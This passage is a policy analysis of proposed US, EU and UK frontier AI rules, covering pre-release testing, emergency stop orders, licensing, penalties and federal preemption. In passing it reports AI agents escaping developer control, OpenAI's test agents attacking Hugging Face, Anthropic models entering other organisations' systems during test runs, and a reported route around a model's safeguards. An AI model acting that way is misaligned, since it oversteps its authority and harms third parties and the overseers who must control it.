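Two Democratic senators disagree about how much testing the government should do. Amy Klobuchar told Reuters that she wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell went further, saying that meaningful legislation would require scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons.

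Staff at the national laboratories know how nuclear weapons work and can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one. Private testers cannot easily match this because much of that knowledge is classified. Officials who tested every company's models could also compare them, which would help prevent a decision based on a complaint about a single model.

Under S. 5616, officials would have designed the test, and the developer would have run it, sent in the results and notified the new office before release. The test would have compared the model with a baseline of what a person could do without any covered frontier model. A company couldn't have defended a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival already sold one, because the baseline left out the rival's model too.

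The office could then start a review of up to 90 days. If it found that the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risks to national security, it could prohibit deployment. The developer could ask for a second review of up to 90 days, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who also had 90 days to decide. A developer that did both in turn might wait about nine months for a final answer.

The bill required developers to notify the office, not to get its permission, though some descriptions call it a licensing office. Officials could choose whether to conduct a review, and the text didn't expressly forbid a developer to release its model during one. The Secretary could have filled that gap with regulations on timing. Without them, a developer might have been able to release a model the same day it notified the office.

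The main argument against testing before release is that it delays releases. Companies update their models almost every week, and S. 5616 didn't explain when an updated model needed a new notice. Its 90-day period also began only when the office "accepted" a notice, so a slow or hostile official could have delayed it. Supporters can reply that when review is optional, officials can skip it for minor updates. A better statute would start the period when the notice arrived, clear the model automatically if the office missed the deadline, and require a new notice only after a significant gain in capability.

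Staffing may be a harder problem. S. 5616 authorised $50 million for its office and required at least eight agencies to lend it staff. ARI would have government examiners do all the checking at first, partly because it sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Accredited firms would later share the compliance work. ARI expects the government to keep enough expertise, but probably not enough people, to examine every developer continuously.

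A test before release also misses danger that arises earlier. S. 5616 defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used an untested model internally for as long as it liked. In its letter, the coalition also asks for examination before internal deployment. That would help, but a model can act on real computers during training, as OpenAI's did. A useful internal test would therefore have to be run at intervals throughout training.

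### Restrictions without an AI statute

The government can force a model offline even if Congress never passes any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's newest models offline until 30 June. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company that can't check the nationality of every user and employee may have to switch a model off for everyone, which is probably why American customers lost access too.

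According to Third Way, the government acted because another company reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. That is a legitimate worry if the model can do serious harm without them. But testers have found ways around the safeguards of many released models, so the important question was how much more Fable would help an attacker than those models would. The report also calls for caution because it came from a competitor, which gains customers when a rival's model goes offline.

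In the earlier dispute, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The department replied that it did not intend to break the law and that a private contractor should not have a veto over military operations.

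The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington, hearing a related case, declined to suspend the designation.

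Both sides had a point about the contract, since a supplier may refuse to sell for certain uses and a customer may buy elsewhere. The designation is harder to defend, because it was meant to push the department's other contractors away from Anthropic as well. The department had wanted to use Claude more freely, so the designation wasn't a finding that Claude was too dangerous to use. After this, Anthropic has good reason to fear a law that lets the same administration stop its models.

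ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria, but it names no blocked model and gives no source. The June suspension shows that the government is willing to intervene, but it concerned models that Anthropic had already released, and one case doesn't establish a regular practice. If officials privately ask companies to hold models back, outsiders would have difficulty finding out. A statute requiring written reasons for every such request would at least make the practice visible to Congress.

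### An order from the Commerce Secretary

Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace this improvisation with a formal power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to the whole model or to particular users, purposes or means of access. It could also make a safeguard a condition, for example by forbidding use of the model until the company had secured the weights.

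The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. The order would take effect when the company received it and last no more than 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days, supported by a written finding, and renew it any number of times, each time with a new finding based on current facts. Without a renewal, the two orders could last a total of 135 days.

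A company would have ten days to request a hearing inside the Commerce Department. The Secretary would have to show the company the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order, then decide within 30 days. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but in federal contracting law, which uses the phrase for suspending contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a fairly low standard, and the Secretary could choose the official who conducts the hearing.

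The burden of proof would shift to the company once the case reached court. A judge could overturn a final order only if the company showed that it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. MetLife's successful challenge to its designation shows that this is possible. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the judge decided otherwise.

Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The Secretary could therefore halt a product launch for 45 days, then let the order expire and avoid any judgement on whether it was justified. The Secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but a six-week delay might be enough to help a rival. The bill also requires publication of final orders but not provisional ones, although congressional committees would receive a copy within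 three days.

The trigger is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material, so the definition, read literally, covers a risk that exists now even if the harm could be years away. Congress could fix this by limiting orders to cases where, without government action, serious harm is likely before the order expires.

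Under the bill, a final order must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, and the assessment must apply those methods. This could discourage the department from publishing any, because officials would have more freedom without them. The bill should require the department to publish methods within a fixed time.

The bill does protect companies in other ways. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and, if the company could remove the danger, how to do so. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the company met those conditions, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. If Anthropic had received such an order in June, its engineers would have known what to repair.

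*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, largely welcomes the bill but points out that the only report that must reach the Secretary is a verifier's 72-hour referral, and only about five companies would have a verifier. Smaller developers' incident reports would go to an under secretary with no duty to pass them on. The commentary also says the bill gives officials no power to investigate. This is slightly overstated, because they could order an extra assessment of a very large developer and read the verifier's full files. For other developers the gap is serious, since the Secretary could stop a model but couldn't demand the documents needed to decide whether to.

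### An order from a judge

Anthropic has proposed that a judge make this decision. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reported in October that under the company's draft the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. There would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

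This list is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic told AFP that its proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Baker Botts describes the text as an early, private draft. The press accounts don't say how long a judge's order would last or what standard of proof would apply.

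Requiring a judge's approval protects a company from an official who has a grudge or misunderstands the evidence. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side. The order can last up to 14 days and can usually be extended once. If Anthropic's draft allowed this, the slowness of courts would be a minor problem. Judges' lack of technical knowledge is more troubling, because the government would have to quickly explain a complicated danger to someone who may never have seen one like it.

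Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He seems right about the power to stop a model. If the evidence was suggestive but incomplete, the Secretary could act under the FRONTIER Act without first persuading a judge, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would keep running until a judge was persuaded.

Under ARI's intermediate proposal, officials named in the statute could stop a model immediately, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then remain in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. The Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block releases and a right to challenge the decision in court, but they hadn't settled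 how much power officials would have.

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | How long | When a judge becomes involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | A Commerce under secretary, before release | No limit stated | No special procedure |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | After a final order, if the company sues |
| ARI | Senior officials named in the statute | 72 hours, longer if the government goes to court | When the government asks for an extension |
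| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not reported | Before the order takes effect |

The June suspension illustrates how the schemes differ, assuming each had been in force and officials had believed that the way around Fable's safeguards created an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have issued a provisional order on 12 June. Even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing that day, the department would have had until 12 July to decide. The suspension ended on 30 June, so it could have begun and ended without a hearing or any involvement by a judge.

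Under ARI's scheme, the government could also have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to go to court by 15 June or let Fable back online. Under Anthropic's draft, Fable would have stayed online until officials convinced a judge. ARI's scheme seems the best of the three, because it allows an immediate response to an emergency and makes officials defend their evidence within days. The FRONTIER Act could adopt it with a short amendment requiring the Secretary to seek a judge's approval of any provisional order lasting more than 72 hours.

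The bills would also limit who in government can restrict a model. Anthropic's draft would bar every federal body except the Commerce Department from trying to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Reuters. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any attempt to bypass that procedure.

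That protection is narrow because it depends on the reason the government gives. If officials said a new export directive was meant to keep a technology away from China, or to prevent a danger short of catastrophe, the FRONTIER Act's limit might not apply. It also probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic in February, when the Pentagon objected to the terms of use. A court could examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but that would take time. Congress could extend the limit to any order that takes a frontier model out of general use because of what the model can do.

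None of these powers would have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until a week after the attack, so nobody could have asked the Secretary or a judge for an order in time. Afterwards, an order might have kept OpenAI from resuming similar tests until it had isolated them better. But the government would first have had to show a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused nothing on that scale. A stop power is therefore most useful when officials already have good information, so the weak incident reporting in the state laws is a more serious problem.

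### A licence to train or deploy

Under a stop power, a model may run unless the government makes a case against it, while a licensing system requires the developer to make the case for running it first. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the model can therefore run only under the stop power.

OpenAI called for licensing in 2023. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a licensing system based on training compute. Before a very large training run, a developer would assess the risks and seek approval from its government, and there would be a further check before release. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, which would make an unapproved run harder to hide.

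The case for requiring permission in advance is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible. A company can obey an order to switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Thieves could also copy the weights of a dangerous model soon after training. If the model is most likely to escape during training, even a check before release would be too late.

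The most serious objection to licensing training runs is that nobody can yet prove a new frontier model safe, especially before training it. A licensing official would have to approve runs on little evidence or refuse almost all of them. Drug approval is only partly a useful comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration has clinical trial results to review, and it aims to decide a standard application about ten months after accepting it. The licensing official would have no equivalent of a trial, and ten months is a long time in AI development.

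An official who can refuse permission can also delay a company without giving a reason. After the events of February and June, a developer in a dispute with the administration would have reason to worry that its next licence would be delayed. Supporters of licensing could propose published criteria, a short deadline, automatic approval if the deadline passes, and an appeal to a court. Those rules would remove much of the danger of abuse, but automatic approval would let through the applications that officials found hardest to judge.

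A general licence for training is therefore hard to justify until there are better tests. The argument about irreversible steps supports a narrower rule for open weights. Congress could require a large developer to give 30 days' notice and hand over its test results before publishing the weights of a frontier model. The developer would not need permission, but officials would have time to use the stop power while an order could still have an effect.

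## Choosing the regulator, the penalties and the reach of the law

These duties have little effect unless an official can recognise a breach and is willing to act on it. In California and New York, a state office receives the companies' reports and the attorney general decides whether to sue. The attorney general of Illinois can also ask for a developer's audit report. The FRONTIER Act would divide the work similarly between the Commerce Department and the US attorney general. The EU gives all of this work to the European Commission, which includes the AI Office and can question a company, evaluate its models and fine it.

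### The offices that would do the work

Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. It also hosts the state's cybersecurity centre, so some of its staff would understand a report about stolen weights, but fewer would know how to interpret a report that a model had deceived its developer. The attorney general has experienced litigators, but his office would probably need outside help to judge whether a developer had run a test properly.

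New York chose as its regulator the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules on them since 2017. Its examiners deal with the same companies year after year, and that experience is probably more useful here than experience of emergencies. They still have to learn about AI, and the department must compete for specialists with developers that pay far more.

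The EU AI Office already had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, although many of them work on research and adoption. It can also consult its scientific panel, whose members include the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The federal regulator would be a new under secretary for AI security. In the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, the Commerce Secretary appoints this official without the Senate vote that most under secretaries need. The June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and had it analyse audit reports. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the center, which already tests models for Commerce. Congress should put the center's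 testers under the new under secretary, or two Commerce offices will compete for the same few experts.

The Commerce Department is an awkward place to put a regulator because it also promotes American industry. Its handling of chip exports drew criticism in November. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a suspected smuggler of Nvidia chips until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nobody has proved wrongdoing, but such suspicions would weaken an official who had to decide whether to stop an American company's best model. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it separated the jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power, which a single agency had held.

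The bill offers some protection against a passive federal regulator, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and verifiers' findings, and could also sue for the federal penalties. However, a suit by the US attorney general would block any new state suit against the same company over the same violations and pause an existing one. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue it, settle cheaply and keep the states from suing. Congress could prevent this by requiring a judge to hear the states before approving a settlement.

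### Who pays for the regulator

New York can recover the new office's costs from the large developers that office oversees, as the department already does with banks and insurers. SB 53 and the EU AI Act impose no supervisory fee on developers, so taxpayers fund oversight under those laws.

The FRONTIER Act would charge developers a fee, but it may cover only the cost of running the register of large developers. It would not pay for licensing verifiers, reading incident reports or preparing emergency orders, and the bill authorises no other money. The fee would also come too late, because the under secretary would have to do most of the preparatory work within 180 days and developers would not start paying until a year after enactment.

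A broader fee would hardly burden the companies. If the office employed 50 specialists at a full cost of $400,000 a year each, they would cost $20 million a year in total. Divided among five developers, that would be $4 million each, or 0.02% of turnover for a company with $20 billion in annual sales. With this funding, the office could match more of the salaries its staff could earn elsewhere.

AI spending is a better basis for the fee than profit, because many AI developers lose money while spending billions. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU charges very large platforms a fee capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss can pay nothing.

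### A breach that lasts 60 days

Imagine a large developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion. In its framework, it promises to run a particular security check before staff use a new model internally. It skips the check and uses the model for 60 days before anyone stops it.

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. It doesn't make each day a separate violation, so a violation lasting 60 days would most naturally count as one. New York's cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The FRONTIER Act also has a $1 million cap but expressly counts each day separately, so the maximum penalty for the same 60 days would be $60 million.

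In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for this developer is $600 million. The Commission would have to show that the developer breached the AI Act itself, for example by failing to reduce systemic risk, because breaking a promise in its framework is only evidence of a breach.

| Law or bill | Ceiling on the most natural reading | Share of annual turnover | Ceiling if every day is a violation |
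|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | $60 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million | 0.005% | $178 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $60 million | 0.3% | $60 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | $600 million |

The New York figure in the last column is $1 million for the first day plus $3 million for each of the other 59. A court might well reject counting by the day, since the statute doesn't mention days.

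Prosecutors could also count each broken promise as a separate violation. If the developer skipped three different checks on each of two models, it arguably committed six violations. The maximum penalty would then be $6 million in California, $16 million in New York and $360 million under the FRONTIER Act. It would stay at $600 million in the EU, where the gravity and duration of a breach affect the fine but not the maximum.

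Under California's older consumer laws, the total penalty can depend heavily on how courts count violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted a great many communications as separate violations. The state's current lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on similar laws, so a small penalty per violation might still produce a large total.

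A $1 million penalty is about 26 minutes of this developer's revenue. If isolating a server properly costs $2 million, a company that cared only about money would skip the work in California even if it was certain to be caught. Under the FRONTIER Act, the potential penalty would exceed that cost on the third day. Publicity and lawsuits give companies other reasons to comply, but California should at least increase the penalty for each day a violation continues.

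The Illinois law may do more to expose breaches than to punish them. Its yearly audits could reveal a skipped check that prosecutors might otherwise never learn about, no matter how high the fine is.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have gaps in what they penalise. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one could break the law by failing to report an incident and not face this penalty. The FRONTIER Act's general penalties cover every frontier developer, but its list of punishable violations for very large developers omits the duty to show officials the unredacted verification report. The list also includes the provision that lets state attorneys general opt in, which a developer cannot violate. This looks like a numbering mistake, and Congress should correct it.

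The bill's heaviest penalties are for defying an emergency order to stop or restrict a model. The company could owe $10 million a day, so after 60 days it would owe as much as the EU's maximum fine in the example. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also face up to ten years in prison.

### What the Commission has done since August

By early December 2026, no company was publicly known to have paid a penalty under these frontier AI laws. The Commission has been the most active regulator since its enforcement powers began on 2 August, but so far it has only asked questions.

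Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. In early October the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel to discuss incidents in which AI agents had escaped control. The AI Office then sought details from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relayed a Euronews report, the Commission considered the companies' voluntary explanations inadequate. Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems.

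On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Individual reports therefore give a regulator an incomplete account unless someone compares them and asks what is missing.

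Some coverage, including *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), called this an investigation. Virkkunen said that requests for information were the usual first step and that an investigation could follow. Hardwareluxx reported in mid-October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction.

Any fine over the July attack on Hugging Face would face a legal obstacle. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover the attack. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico. The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase fits a planned trial better than an accidental escape. The Commission has a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was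 already on the market.

The other obstacle is that the article allowing fines for breaking the duties on general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August, although the duties already applied in July. OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not use that article to punish earlier conduct. The Commission could more easily fine a failure that continued into August, or a misleading answer to its questions.

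### Whether federal law should replace state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states from legislating on a subject at all.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to curb such laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them and denied some broadband funding to states whose laws were "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

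The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can erase a state statute this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order does not repeal state law, although an agency can sometimes preempt state law within the powers Congress gave it. Pressure can still work without a court ruling, as it did in Colorado, which replaced its law with a weaker one before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

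The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the blocked laws could include the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. LawAI advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

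The FRONTIER Act's clause covers a narrower subject but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

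The bill doesn't define "new", so the courts would have to decide whether the clause covers existing state laws. If "new" means created after the federal law passes, SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law would survive, and companies would have to follow them alongside the federal rules. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which suggests that Congress means to displace existing ones.

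The clause is also broader than the federal duties that would replace state law. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. Developer C, the specialist in efficient models from the earlier comparison, would owe no federal disclosures, and states could not require any either. Limiting preemption to developers that owe the corresponding federal duty would close this gap.

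Stranger still, the clause blocks light state rules but seems to leave room for heavy ones. California could not pass a new law requiring a developer to publish its test results, but it might still be able to require a way to shut a model down, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have, because a shutdown duty involves no disclosure, audit or report. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". The principle is sensible, but companies hoping for a single set of national rules would not get one.

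Trahan's outline of 19 November would make the federal law a minimum standard that displaces only weaker state laws. But it is often unclear which of two laws is weaker. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is looser than the federal 72 hours, but the July bill has no equivalent to California's whistleblower protections. The Illinois audit covers more than the federal one but guarantees the auditor less access. Courts should compare the laws provision by provision, because a judgement on a whole statute could displace its strongest provisions along with its weakest. Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unknown how her version would handle this.

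### The arguments over preemption

Companies mainly object to the cost of following many different laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Schruers wanted a "harmonized national approach" and did not see preemption as a goal in itself.

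CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. It is therefore a poor argument for displacing SB 53 or RAISE, which contain almost the same duties and bind only a few frontier developers, not small businesses.

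State legislators reply that they acted because Congress did not. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, who signed the letter, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year clause comes from the June draft, although Keith attributes it to the FRONTIER Act. The objection that three years is too long applies more strongly to the July bill, which would displace state rules indefinitely.

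Fiefia also accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep subjects such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. That division makes frontier AI a strong candidate for federal law, because a model stolen in Utah can be used outside the state. This is a reason to replace state duties with federal ones that work, but Congress has not passed any.

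Alan Butler, EPIC's director, argued on the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. CSIS similarly thinks Congress could reach a national law sooner by letting state frameworks develop and borrowing from them. The Illinois audit supports this view, since a federal law that froze state rules in 2025 would probably have prevented it. The best argument for a single rule is that engineers should not have to write four versions of the same report after a serious incident. But SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, so states can reduce duplication without losing their laws.

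### Developers based abroad

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative there, whom the AI Office can contact and hold responsible. South Korea also requires larger foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative.

The reach of American laws depends more on a company's connections with the country. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't require a Californian headquarters, but the state can enforce the law only against companies that do enough business there for its courts to have jurisdiction. RAISE applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The FRONTIER Act covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so it would probably cover a Chinese company that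 sold access to Americans, but it would not cover one that sold only within China.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require foreign developers to appoint a legal representative, and Congress should add that requirement. It would help most against companies that want to keep American customers. A foreign company with no assets in the United States could ignore a penalty, and if it had published its model's weights, Americans could keep running the model.

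For now, the compute thresholds exclude foreign developers more effectively than the jurisdiction rules do. Both models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations by mid-2025 were American. The EU's lower threshold also covers developers such as Huawei if they offer their models in the EU. SB 53's broad definition will therefore do little to address concerns about Chinese models until more of them cross the American threshold.

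The duties overlap heavily for the largest American companies. A company that follows the EU's Code has already done most of the work that California and New York require. CSIS found that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state. A developer can write one framework that meets the strictest requirement on each subject, and use the shortest deadline for every incident. The penalties are harder to combine, because the 60-day breach could lead to separate cases in California, New York and the EU, and a settlement in one would not necessarily end the others.

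### Britain's missing bill

Britain has no equivalent law. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July but has not introduced a bill. The UK Government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier legislation. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

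The UK has much of the expertise that other governments are trying to hire. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily and can refuse or limit access. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the safety-framework duties on its models come from the EU and American states. A short British bill could give the institute a legal right to test designated developers' models, including models used only internally, without first settling every other question about AI regulation.
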